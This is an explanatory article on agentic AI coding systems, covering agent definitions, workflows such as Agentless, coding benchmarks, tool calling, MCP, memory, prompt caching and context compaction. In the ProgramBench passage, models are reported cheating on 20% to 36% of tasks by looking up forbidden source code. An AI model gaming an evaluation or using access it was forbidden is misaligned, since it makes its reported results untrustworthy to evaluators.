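# Agentic AI systems for code: tools, memory, roles and multi-agent coordination

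## What makes a language model system an agent

A large language model is a program that takes text and produces a continuation of it. Models read and write in tokens, which are often shorter than a word, and the companies that sell access to them bill by the token. The simplest way to program with a model is to describe the code in a prompt and copy it from the answer. An agentic AI system runs the model in a loop. At each step, the model can search files, run commands or edit code, and it uses the result to choose the next step. Programmers use these systems to fix bugs, add features and build whole programs. Some systems divide the work among several agents running at once.

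People use the word "agent" loosely. In *Agentless*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) noted that agent-based approaches to software had no fixed definition. The programmer Simon Willison, in a blog note titled *Building effective agents*, complained that most people who use the term assume everyone shares their definition. This vagueness causes problems when someone claims that five agents do better than one, because the claim is meaningless without knowing what counts as an agent.

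### From one answer to a loop

Suppose a user reports that a date library gives the wrong weekday for 29 February. The library's code is in a repository, which holds a software project's files and their recorded history. With a single prompt, the model receives the report and perhaps a few pasted files, then writes a fix. It cannot open other files or check whether the fix works.

In an agent, ordinary software called the harness sends the model a bug report and a list of tools. The model replies with a request, say to search the repository for the word "weekday". The harness runs the search, adds the request and its output to the conversation, and calls the model again. The next request may be to open a file, and the one after that to run the project's automated tests, which are small programs that call the code with known inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. Through further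 requests, the model edits a line, reruns the tests, and revises the edit when a test fails. The loop ends when the model replies without a request or reaches a limit on steps or cost programmed into the harness. The result is a patch, a set of edits that the project's maintainers can apply or reject.

The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the harness resends the history each time. All of it has to fit in the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account in one call. Resending the history also makes token counts climb quickly. Vals AI, a testing company, ran models on 500 real bug reports and feature requests for its *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard. Claude Opus 5 used 1.09 million tokens per task on average and took nearly ten minutes, at a cost of $1.29.

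The harness behind that result, mini-SWE-agent, is very small and gives the model only one tool, the bash command line. Harnesses still affect results, so a score describes the model and harness together. Vals AI lists GPT-5.5 at 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% in Codex, OpenAI's own coding product. The Codex runs cost about half as much and took under two minutes instead of seven, so the gap may reflect less work per task rather than worse tools.

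### The loop in symbols

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, give a definition precise enough to count agents with. They write an agent as four parts:

- Φ, the reasoning policy, which in practice is the language model;
- 𝒜, the action space, meaning every tool call open to the agent, each made of a tool and permitted settings for it;
- M, the agent's internal memory;
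- π, the decision function, which takes the history so far and returns an action.

At each step *t* three things happen:

aₜ = π(hₜ)

oₜ = E(aₜ)

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ)

Here hₜ is the history at step *t*, aₜ is the action, E is the environment (for code, the repository and the machine it runs on), and oₜ is the observation it returns. The sign ⊕ means "append". The initial history h₀ holds only the task. In the weekday example, h₀ is the bug report, a₀ is the search for "weekday", o₀ is the list of matching files, and h₁ is all three together. If the history outgrows the context window, the harness in this scheme truncates it. Other harnesses replace the older part with a summary, a technique called compaction.

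The four parts overlap. The model Φ computes π by taking the history and writing some reasoning, then the next tool call. M does not appear in the three equations because the history takes its place. The notation does specify that each action depends on the results of earlier actions, and that observations come from outside the model. For example, whether a test passes does not depend on what the model has written about it. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, calls such results "ground truth" and treats them as essential to an agent's progress.

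Kim and colleagues define a system of agents as one or more agents with a shared environment, a topology (who can send messages to whom) and a policy for combining their results and ending the work. Each agent has its own history and decision function, so a practical way to count agents is to count the loops that keep separate histories.

### When a task calls for a loop

Plenty of programming questions need no agent, and Kim and colleagues propose a test for the ones that do. A task is agentic when

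(max over π of 𝔼[R(τ)] − max over g of 𝔼[R(g(x))]) / max over π of 𝔼[R(τ)] > δ

R measures success. The trajectory τ is the full sequence of actions and observations that an interactive policy π produces, while g is a function that maps the task x to an answer in one pass. 𝔼 is the average over tasks and chance events, and δ is a threshold that varies with the task. The formula subtracts the best score possible without interaction from the best score possible with it, then divides the difference by the best score with interaction.

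On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bug-fixing tasks, Xia and colleagues list GPT-4 at 2.67% when it received the most relevant files and had to write the patch directly, and at 18.00% inside SWE-agent, an early agent with tools for reading and editing a repository. The gain as a share of the agent's score is (18.00 − 2.67) / 18.00, or about 0.85. Neither system was the best of its kind, so the figure is only a rough guide, but a ratio that high leaves little doubt that the task called for an agent.

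Three properties of a task produce such a gap: later steps depend on the results of earlier ones, important facts are hidden until the agent looks for them, and the plan has to change as evidence comes in. Fixing a bug in an unfamiliar repository has all three, while a school arithmetic problem from the GSM8K collection has none, because the problem includes all the information needed to solve it.

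The maximum in this test makes sense only if it covers what current models can do in a single pass. Taken literally, g ranges over every possible one-pass function, including one that happens to contain the right patch for each bug report, and interaction would gain nothing over that function. Kim and colleagues accept that "agentic" is therefore relative to current models, and that repository tasks that need a loop today may later need only a single pass. A task that passes the test also does not necessarily need an *agent*, since the formula compares interaction only with a single pass and omits the options in between, such as a fixed program that calls the model a hundred times.

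### Agents and workflows

For those in-between systems, most practitioners now cite a distinction from Anthropic, which calls the whole family "agentic systems" and divides it by who controls the order of events. In a workflow, the model fills in each step of a path that a programmer has set in code, while in an agent, the model directs its own process and use of tools. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, because they are predictable, and agents for tasks where the number of steps can't be known in advance. It warns that agents cost more and that their errors can compound, and advises developers to start with the simplest approach that works, which may be a single well-written prompt.

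Agentless (Xia et al., 2024), the best-known workflow for code, fixes a bug in three stages.

1. *Locate.* The program shows the model the repository's tree of file names and has it list the likeliest culprits. A second search, by similarity between the bug report and the code, adds candidates, and the top three files go forward. The model next sees only the headings of the classes and functions in those files and picks the relevant ones, then reads their full code and names the places to edit. The program samples this last step four times.
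2. *Repair.* For each of the four sets of locations the model writes ten patches, 40 in all.
3. *Validate.* The model writes 40 candidate tests meant to reproduce the bug. The program keeps those that do reproduce it on the original code and takes the most common version. It runs the project's existing tests on all 40 patches and keeps those with the fewest failures, then runs the new test on these. Among the survivors it submits the patch that occurs most often, ignoring differences in spacing and comments.

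The model makes many judgements, but it never determines the next step. Test results go to the selecting program, not back to the model.

With GPT-4o, Agentless solved 96 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, or 32%, at $0.70 per task. That beat every open-source agent of the time. SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 23% at $1.62 per task and used more than six times as many tokens. The best closed commercial system reached 43%, so the result does not show that agents are inferior in general. Agentless's validation stage was also less reliable than the 32% suggests. The model produced a test that reproduced the bug for 213 of the 300 tasks, but only 94 of those tests showed the bug as fixed when run on the developers' own fix.

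Xia and colleagues gave three reasons for keeping decisions away from the model. Models tend to misuse elaborate tools, they get lost when choosing freely among many actions, and they build on their own mistakes when they cannot tell misleading feedback from useful feedback. These reasons concerned the models of 2024, and the first is much weaker now that models do well with only a command line. The paper also remarked that a mistaken step is hard to find in a run of 30 or 40 steps. That remark holds up better, and runs have since grown longer.

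Fixed pipelines still have some uses. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used a simplified Agentless for its reasoning models, partly because fixed stages let researchers focus the training on writing the patch. However, a fixed pipeline cannot return to an earlier stage. When every patch fails validation, an agent can reconsider where the bug is, while Agentless drops the new test and picks a patch based on the old ones.

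### Hard cases

A loop alone does not make a language model system an agent. Suppose a programmer has a model draft a function, criticise the draft and revise it, three times. The model is in a loop but chooses no actions. Anthropic calls this pattern "evaluator-optimizer" and classes it as a workflow. If the critic's verdict determines when to stop, the model controls one yes-or-no decision, which is a small step towards agency. An agent with tools that rereads its own patch before finishing is still one agent. Kim and colleagues state that self-reflection does not turn a single agent into a team, because it takes place within one line of decisions.

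Whether sampling many answers and taking a vote involves agents depends on what is sampled. Forty patches, each generated by a single model call and then put to a majority vote, as in Agentless, involve no agent. Forty complete runs, each with its own tool calls and history, are forty agents. Kim and colleagues would class them as an "independent" multi-agent system, even though the runs never exchange messages. One can fairly object that the runs are hardly a team if they don't work together, but the classification lets experimenters separate the effect of repeated attempts from that of collaboration.

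A model prompted to write first as a programmer and then as a tester in the same conversation is one agent, because both roles share one history and one loop. The tester's context includes every argument the programmer made for the code. If the tester instead runs in its own conversation and receives only the finished patch, there are two agents, even if both run on the same model. The separation matters because the second tester works from different information.

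Sources disagree about whether Agentless is an agent. Its makers say it is not, and it does not meet Anthropic's definition. Yet *PatchPilot* (2025), a paper on a rival system, lists it among the "patching agents", as the leading example of those with "human-based planning". An older, broader definition explains how it can be classed this way. In *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents*, Xi, Chen and colleagues (2023) adopt the general definition from AI research, that an agent is an artificial entity that perceives its surroundings, makes decisions and acts on them. They divide an agent into a brain (mainly the language model), perception and action. Agentless arguably fits this definition if the program and model are taken together, since the whole system reads a repository, makes decisions and produces a patch. The model alone does not control what happens next, so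 the dispute is mostly about whether to count the surrounding program as part of what makes the decisions.

The narrower sense is more useful for code because it separates systems that can change course from systems that cannot, though some cases remain doubtful. Anthropic's guide classes as a workflow an arrangement in which a central model breaks a task into parts and hands them to other models, even though the central model decides the parts as it goes. By the guide's own definition, such a model looks much like an agent, and it is one when it also reacts to the results and assigns further work.

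### What the coding benchmarks measure

Most evidence about coding systems comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. Some of these benchmarks are agentic and others are not. In HumanEval and MBPP, the model writes a single function from a short description, and a few tests check it. The description is complete and there is no repository to explore, so Kim and colleagues count HumanEval as non-agentic. A high HumanEval score is therefore little evidence that a team of agents can work well in a real project.

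SWE-bench, from 2023, moved to whole repositories. It contains 2,294 GitHub issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 Python projects. The system receives an issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, and must produce a patch. Hidden tests then check that the patch fixes the issue and that everything that worked before still works. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three reviewing each one, and in August 2024 published the 500 they judged sound as SWE-bench Verified, which was the standard measure of coding ability for about a year and a half.

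In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026), OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Its engineers had audited 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, did not consistently solve, and found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the issue never mentioned. For example, one imported a function named `get_annotation`, a name that a correct solution had no reason to use. Other tests checked for features that the issue did not describe. The benchmark was also contaminated, meaning that models had seen the problems and their solutions in training. Every leading model that OpenAI tested for this could reproduce the original fix, or exact wording from the problem, for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given little more than a task's identifier.

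Contamination also affects whether a task is agentic. A model that has memorized the patch can act as the one-pass function g in the agentic-task test, so interaction doesn't improve its result on that problem.

Scores still kept rising. Vals AI listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% by 1 September 2026 and retired the benchmark as saturated. OpenAI had found faults in at least 82 of the 500 problems, about 16%, and described those problems as extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. If all 82 were impossible, no model could score above about 84%. A score of 97% could mean that newer models are better at guessing unstated requirements from the conventions of the surrounding code, or that they have seen the answers.

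OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer tasks built in a similar way, as a replacement. In a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of those tasks were also broken, and it withdrew the recommendation. It attributed much of the problem to the tests, which a project's developers write to check one particular change, often after a long discussion, rather than to judge every correct solution someone else might submit.

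In newer benchmarks, the system builds a whole project from scratch. Each of the 104 tasks in *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) starts with an empty folder and a requirements document averaging about 18,800 tokens. The system has to produce an installable Python library, which is scored on the original library's test suite. In December 2025 the best systems passed around 40% of the tests, and a common failure was declaring the job finished too early. By November 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 75.3, according to *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026). In *NL2Repo-Pro*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026) have since extended the idea to 150 libraries with a median of 74,000 lines of code. They caution that the share of tests passed can overstate how much of a delivered library works.

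*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) removes even the detailed specification. It gives the system the user documentation and a working program that it can run but not read, and has it write new source code that behaves the same way. The 200 programs range from small command-line utilities to the database SQLite and the video tool FFmpeg. The hidden tests compare only behaviour, so the new version can use any design or programming language. The system must run the original to learn how it handles an odd input, which makes the benchmark a nearly pure case of hidden information. None of the nine models tested in May 2026 fully reproduced a single program; the best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. The researchers also had to cut off internet access. In a trial with access, their automated judges flagged the three stronger models for cheating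 on 20% to 36% of tasks, mostly for looking up the original source code, even though cheating was expressly forbidden.

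## Tool use: how an agent reads, runs and changes code

Each request the model makes in the loop is a tool call, which must follow a format the harness can parse.

### A single tool call

The harness first adds a description of each tool to the prompt: a name, an explanation in plain English, and a schema, which lists the parameters the tool accepts. Most harnesses use JSON, a text format for structured data. A search tool for the date library might look like this:

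```json
{
  "name": "search",
  "description": "Find text in the repository. Returns matching lines with file names and line numbers.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "text": {"type": "string"},
      "folder": {"type": "string"}
    },
    "required": ["text"]
  }
}
```

To use the tool, the model writes a request:

```json
{"type": "tool_use", "id": "call_02", "name": "search",
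 "input": {"text": "def weekday", "folder": "datelib"}}
```

The harness checks the request against the schema, runs the search, and appends the result to the conversation under the same identifier:

```json
{"type": "tool_result", "tool_use_id": "call_02",
 "content": "datelib/core.py:88: def weekday(year, month, day):"}
```

If the folder does not exist, the result is an error message, and the model has to work out from it what to change.

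A schema controls the form of a request but little of its meaning. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of a schema that requires a due date to be a string but doesn't show whether to write "2024-11-06" or "Nov 6, 2024". In Anthropic's internal tests, adding a few sample calls to the tool's description raised accuracy on complicated parameters from 72% to 90%.

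### A bug fix from report to patch

Suppose the bug report states that `weekday(2024, 2, 29)` returns Friday, although that day was a Thursday. An agent with a shell and an editing tool might proceed as follows.

1. *Reproduce the failure.* The model has only the user's word for the bug. It runs the function for 29 February and 1 March 2024 and gets Friday both times. It also runs the existing tests, which all pass. The bug is real, the tests miss it, and the library gives two consecutive days the same weekday.
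2. *Search.* The model does not yet know where the code is. A search for `def weekday` returns line 88 of `core.py`.
3. *Read.* The model knows the place but not the cause. The code around line 88 shows that `weekday` calls a function named `day_of_year`, which adds the extra day of a leap year when `month >= 2`. The extra day should count only from March onwards.
4. *Edit.* The model now has an explanation that fits both results from the first step. It changes `>= 2` to `> 2`, and the tool returns the altered lines, so the model can check that the edit is in the right place.
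5. *Run the tests.* The model expects success. The function now returns Thursday, but a test that passed earlier fails. It converts 10 February 2024 to a day number and back, and gets 9 February.
6. *Read again.* The model knows that its edit caused the new failure, but not how. The test calls `from_day_of_year` in `convert.py`, and that function contains the same `month >= 2`. The two mistakes used to cancel out.
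7. *Repair.* The model knows what to change. It corrects the second function and adds a test for 29 February, and the tool confirms both edits.
8. *Run the tests again.* The model has a fix that should work but no evidence yet. Every test passes, including the new one.
9. *Stop.* The model replies with a summary and no tool call, and the harness saves the edits as a patch.

The fifth step matters most because the bug report didn't mention the second function. A model that wrote the obvious one-line fix from a single prompt would have broken that function.

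*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez et al., 2024) found that successful runs began by reproducing the bug or searching for its location, and from the fifth turn on consisted mostly of editing and running code. Successful runs took a median of 12 steps, while unsuccessful ones averaged 21.

### ReAct and the design of the interface

The pattern of reasoning, acting and reading the result comes from ReAct, a method that Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2022. The model writes a short thought before each action, and the result informs the next thought. SWE-agent applied this pattern to repositories, and its designers tested how much the form of the tools mattered.

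The SWE-agent paper argues that the Linux shell suits people better than models. The shell has no simple command for replacing a few lines in the middle of a file, and it gives no feedback when an edit leaves the code invalid. SWE-agent therefore added its own commands on top of the shell. Its search command lists matches only if there are 50 or fewer, and otherwise returns a message to narrow the query. A viewer shows 100 lines of a file at a time. An edit command replaces a range of lines and displays the result. Edits that introduce syntax errors are rejected by a linter, a program that checks code for obvious mistakes.

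With GPT-4 Turbo on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, removing or changing one part at a time gave these results:

| Version of the interface | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| Edit command without the linter | 15.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search that shows one match at a time | 12.0% |
| Viewer showing 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer showing the whole file | 12.7% |
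| Full history instead of the last five results | 15.0% |
| No worked demonstration in the prompt | 16.3% |
| Shell only, with demonstration | 11.0% |
| Shell only, without demonstration | 7.3% |

The one-at-a-time search, which resembled the search box of an ordinary code editor, did worse than having no search commands at all. The model kept stepping through matches until it had used up its budget or its context window. The linter helped because one failed edit tended to lead to more. An attempted edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failure the chance fell to 57.2%.

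Yang, Jimenez and colleagues report that SWE-agent gains 10.7 percentage points over the plain shell, a figure that others often repeat. In that comparison, SWE-agent had a demonstration and the shell agent did not. When both have the demonstration, the gain is 7.0 points. The smaller differences in the table are between five and nine tasks each, so they are weak evidence individually.

### Back to the shell

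Mini-SWE-agent drops almost all of this and uses a bash-only loop of about 100 lines of code, yet the top three models on Vals AI's SWE-bench Verified leaderboard all ran in it. The models had changed too, so that result alone doesn't show that interfaces have stopped mattering. Two experiments in 2026 avoided this problem by holding the model fixed.

*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) compares three sets of tools in Codex and Claude Code: the product's defaults, bash with some read-only browsing tools, and a single tool that executes code. Pass rates differed by less than three percentage points, but costs varied more. On repository tasks, the single tool was 19.9% cheaper than the default tools in Codex and 14.4% more expensive in Claude Code, though the Claude Code difference could be due to chance.

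*The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026) compared six interfaces on 65 GitHub issues, with three models and ten attempts per issue, for 11,700 runs. Solve rates were similar across the interfaces, but adding simple search, viewing and editing tools to bash made the results more repeatable. For Qwen3Coder-30B, the weakest model, the chance that nine attempts at the same issue would all succeed rose from 2.0% to 9.4%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it rose from 25.2% to 28.3%. With bash alone, the Qwen model made 3.11 tool-handling errors per run, and Sonnet made 0.54. The extra tools nearly eliminated the Qwen model's malformed commands and cut its broken edits from 1.64 to 0.19 per run.

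SWE-agent's interface most likely made up for weaknesses that newer models mostly no longer have, though there are exceptions. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) describes a Codex run in a test on phone tasks that took ten steps to recover from one apostrophe, which the shell treated as a quotation mark. With a dedicated tool for writing files, the same model needed one call.

### The Model Context Protocol and its cost

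Much of the information programmers use is outside the repository, in issue trackers, error logs and company databases. Without a common standard, every harness would need its own connector for every service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic launched in November 2024, removes that need. The operator of a service writes one MCP server, a program that lists the service's tools and runs calls to them, and any harness that supports the protocol can connect to it. According to Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, developers have built thousands of these servers.

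Most harnesses load every tool description at the start and resend the descriptions with every call to the model. In an example from Anthropic, the descriptions of 58 tools from five servers take up about 55,000 tokens before the user has asked for anything. *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026) lists about the same figure for GitHub's server alone when all 93 of its tools are loaded. That is more than a quarter of a 200,000-token context window.

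Long lists also make the right tool harder to pick. In *HumanMCP* (2026), GPT-4o-mini chose the right tool 98.2% of the time from a list of 10 and 88.2% of the time from a list of 100. That is a small, old model, and newer tests show a smaller drop. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026), loading 128 tool descriptions, most of them irrelevant, lowered accuracy by an average of 2.3% across 14 models, though each condition had only 31 tasks.

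One remedy is to give the model a tool for finding tools, so that the harness loads a tool's description only when the model needs it. In Anthropic's example, this cuts the initial load from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. In its internal tests, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy with large tool collections rose from 79.5% to 88.1%. Another remedy is to avoid MCP where a command-line program does the same job. Simon Willison explains in *Code execution with MCP* (2025), a note on Anthropic's article, that he does this with coding agents.

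### Writing code that calls the tools

Tool results, like tool descriptions, take up space in the model's context. If an agent fetches a long error log with one tool and files it in an issue tracker with another, the model reads the whole log and then writes it out again. An alternative is to present the tools as functions in a programming language. The model then writes a short script that fetches the log, extracts the ten relevant lines and files them, and only what the script prints enters the conversation.

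Anthropic describes a favourable case in which this reduces 150,000 tokens to 2,000, but its average saving on complex research tasks was 37%. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) tested scripts limited to a fixed set of tools on simulated office and software-company work. The scripts used fewer tokens than direct calls, but unrestricted bash scored higher than either, beating direct calls by more than 20 points at the simulated software company. The researchers wrote the 60 tools themselves because the benchmark came with none, and a better set might have narrowed the gap.

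*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) is the most careful test of scripts over MCP, with an analysis plan published before the main runs. Three small open models worked with 42 mock tools for services such as logs and deployments. Scripts cut token use by 70% to 90%. Success rose from 85.7% to 99.2% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 36.1% to 55.5% for Nemotron-3-Nano, with no clear change for Gemma-4.

These gains depended on tool descriptions that said what each tool returns. When Rai removed those notes, Nemotron's success fell to 16.0% and Gemma's from 89.1% to 66.4%, both worse than with ordinary calls. A script has to handle results the model has not seen yet, so without the notes the model must guess whether a result will be a list or a table of named fields. With separate calls, the model can see each result before deciding how to use it.

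Scripts also need a model that writes them reliably. Patel and colleagues found that 11 of 14 models did at least as well with scripts as with JSON calls. The other three were older GPT models, which often wrote the characters `\n` where the script needed an actual line break. The harness needs a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage from faulty or harmful code.

### Errors within a single call

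Anthropic reports that the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and supplying the wrong parameters, especially when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. A model may also ignore the right tool. In *CodeCompass* (2026), a coding agent was told to consult a tool describing the code's architecture before editing any file, but in 51 of 88 runs it never used the tool.

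Malformed arguments, such as a missing parameter, are fairly easy to handle because the harness can reject them immediately. Arguments that look right but refer to something that does not exist are far more common. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) examined 120,801 tool calls from 4,398 SWE-agent runs and confirmed that 9,595 of them (7.9%) relied on a false assumption about the repository or the tools.

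| What the call wrongly assumed | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| A path given to the editor exists | 36.2% |
| A module or package is available to import | 24.5% |
| A function, class or other name exists in the code | 17.5% |
| The arguments fit the tool's schema | 12.7% |
| A path or working folder in a shell command is correct | 7.2% |
| The right file is open, or the line range exists | 2.0% |

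In one example, the agent imported `env` from a module that contained only `Env`. When agents recovered, they took a median of three steps and 22,400 tokens. The schema errors were concentrated in 101 runs, about a dozen in each, which suggests that a model that misunderstands a tool's format tends to keep misunderstanding it.

Such errors appeared in 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful ones, but failed runs were nearly twice as long, which left more chances for an error. Per call, the rates were 8.2% and 6.2%, a much smaller difference. Many of the errors are preventable. Shan and colleagues built a checker that looks up paths and names before a command runs. On 79 affected tasks, it cut token use by 11.8% without reducing the number solved.

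The count leaves out calls that work but return misleading output. Harnesses often shorten long output, and if the missing part contains the only failing test, the model may treat the run as passing. SWE-agent's viewer reduces this risk by showing how many lines are above and below the displayed ones.

Error messages can mislead too. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,184 failed runs on terminal tasks, with models from 2025, and identifies the mistake that decided each one. That mistake was misreading output in 4.4% of the runs and ignoring evidence against an assumption in 4.1%. Acting on an unchecked assumption was much more common, at 30.7%. In one such run, the shell returned `sudo: not found`, which means only that a program called sudo is not installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder it needed, and created it somewhere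 else.

Sometimes the agent repeats itself. *Wink* (2026), a study of misbehaviour in coding agents, treats three or more identical or similar calls in a row as a sign of a loop. In Zhao and colleagues' failed runs, 15% of agents mostly kept repeating the same approach once the run was beyond recovery, and they accounted for 29% of the steps wasted after that point. A harness can't just block repeated calls, because a working agent should rerun the same tests after each edit. The harness has to check whether anything has changed since the last attempt.

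## Memory: what an agent keeps between steps and sessions

An agent needs a record of a failed attempt to avoid repeating it. People call that record memory, but they also use the word for what a model learned in training and for files on a disk, so it helps to distinguish four kinds of memory.

| Kind of memory | What it can hold | Who writes it | When it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers inside the model | General knowledge of languages and well-known libraries, up to the date of training | The company that trains the model | When the user switches to another model |
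| Context | The task and the conversation so far, up to the size of the context window | The harness, from the user's text, the model's replies and the tool results | When the session ends, or earlier if the harness removes something |
| Notes and files | Plans, findings, project rules | The agent or a person | When someone deletes or overwrites them |
| A store searched on demand | Far more than the context window: old conversations, manuals, issue trackers | People, agents, or a program that records and indexes text | When someone deletes it, and in practice whenever no search finds the entry |

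Notes and stores have no effect until the harness or a tool call copies them into the context. Weights and context can partly replace each other as sources of knowledge. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) tested models on four invented software libraries that none could have seen in training. When models had to update code from one version of a library to the next without access to any files, all 154 attempts failed all 12 requirements. With the rules and source code in the prompt, 299 of 300 attempts met at least nine.

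Knowledge stored in a model's weights can also interfere with new information it is given. When the researchers renamed parts of Pydantic, a popular library, and supplied the new names, models used only 30% of the new names correctly when five were changed and 18% when ten were. The models often mixed old and new names in the same file.

### The cost of re-sent history

Suppose each step adds *a* tokens to the history that the harness resends. The model reads *a* tokens at step 1, 2*a* at step 2 and *ka* at step *k*, which makes

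a + 2a + … + ka = a·k(k + 1)/2

tokens in total. With *a* = 2,000 and *k* = 100, the conversation ends at 200,000 tokens, but the model has read 10.1 million. At $4 per million tokens, that costs about $40. A run twice as long costs about four times as much.

Nearly all of those tokens are repeats, and prompt caching makes repeats cheap. While a model processes a prompt, it computes intermediate results for each token. The provider stores these results and reuses them if the next request starts with exactly the same text. Each token is charged at the full price the first time and at the cached price after that. If cached tokens cost $0.40 per million, the bill in the example falls to $4.76, made up of $0.80 for 200,000 new tokens at $4 per million and $3.96 for 9.9 million cached ones.

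Discounts can be larger than that. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists input tokens at $8 per million and cached ones at $0.20, a fortieth of the price. Some providers also charge extra for storing text in the cache. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Prompt caching with Claude*, listed Claude 3 Haiku at $0.25 per million tokens normally, $0.30 to write to the cache and $0.03 to read from it.

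The cache covers only the part of the prompt before the first difference from an earlier request. A harness that puts the current time at the top of the prompt loses the whole discount, and one that adds a tool halfway through a session can lose most of it. Stored results also expire, after five minutes to 24 hours. *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) measured savings of 41% to 80% across four models, with agents that searched the web instead of writing code. Most of the saving came from the 10,000 tokens of fixed instructions at the start of each session.

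Coding agents resend much of the same input from one call to the next. In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026), runs without an AGENTS.md file used an average of 353,010 input tokens per task, 93% of which came from the cache. The number of steps affects total input more than the size of the context does. Mohammadi and colleagues compared six combinations of model and harness on tasks that all six solved. The largest context in any one call varied by a factor of 1.8, while total input varied by a factor of 12.8, from about 294,000 tokens to 3.75 million. The combination that used the least input made five tool calls, and the one that used the most made 79.

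### Context rot

Caching lowers the price of a long history but does not shorten it. Models tend to do worse as their input grows, even when it fits in the context window. This decline is known as context rot.

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on questions about documents, with 32,000 and 128,000 tokens of text. The median model's score fell by 10.4 percentage points at the longer length, and the score of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from 2024, fell by 26.5. Most models also became more likely to invent answers about things the documents never mentioned. In *CL-bench* (2026), which tests whether models can learn new material from their context, every model did worse with longer contexts. But longer material is also harder to learn, so this result does not isolate the effect of length.

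*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) tries to separate the effect of text length from that of competing information. In 126,473 trials with five small open models, it varied both the amount of text around a fact and the content of that text. Adding a single statement that gave a competing value for the same item multiplied the loss of accuracy by 9 to 110. Length explained 2% to 8% of the variation in loss, while the model's attention to the right evidence explained 35% to 58%. The models had at most 3 billion parameters, so these figures may not apply to the large models that run coding agents.

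Mohammadi and colleagues found a compatible result using larger models. They stated 16 rules once and then gave an agent up to 96 unrelated tasks, one at a time. In all seven trials, the agent still followed every rule after about 140,000 tokens. Moving a needed fact up to 128,000 characters away from the edit also made no difference. Scores were already at their maximum, so a small decline could have gone unnoticed.

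If conflicting statements cause most of the harm, coding agents are especially vulnerable, because whenever an agent changes a file, an outdated copy stays in the conversation. After the weekday repair, for example, the agent's history contains both `month >= 2`, from reading the file, and `month > 2`, from editing it.

### Masking and compaction

The simplest remedy is masking, in which the harness replaces all but the latest tool output with a short placeholder and keeps the model's reasoning and tool calls. Tool output makes up around 84% of an average SWE-agent turn, so masking removes most of the text. *Compress What You See, Not What You Say* (2026) points out that it can also remove a name or line of code that looked unimportant when it arrived but is needed for a later edit. The agent can usually recover it by rereading the file.

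Compaction summarises the older history instead. The summary can keep a conclusion drawn from several results, but it requires an extra model call. Compaction also limits the history's length, while a masked history still grows slowly.

*The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025), a study led by JetBrains Research, compared masking with summarising on SWE-bench Verified. The researchers ran SWE-agent for up to 250 turns with five model configurations. Masking kept the last ten results. Summarising condensed 21 turns at a time and left the last ten turns unchanged.

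| Model | Full history | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

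Each cell gives the share of tasks solved and the cost per task. Masking was cheapest in four of the five configurations and solved about as many tasks as summarising did. Summarising cost more partly because it made runs longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash took 52 turns on average with summaries and 44 with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that summaries hide signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. They conclude that both methods save money without a significant loss of performance, but in the last row both did significantly worse than the full history.

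Masking also needs tuning. In OpenHands, another harness, keeping only ten results hurt performance badly, and masking matched summaries only after the researchers raised the number to 58. Combining the two did best in a small test on 50 tasks. The harness masked old output from the start and summarised only every 43 turns, which cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summaries alone.

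Masking results also conflicts with caching. If the harness masks one more result at every turn, the text changes each time, and the cache is useless for everything after the change. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, describes a setting in SWE-agent that avoids this by masking results in batches.

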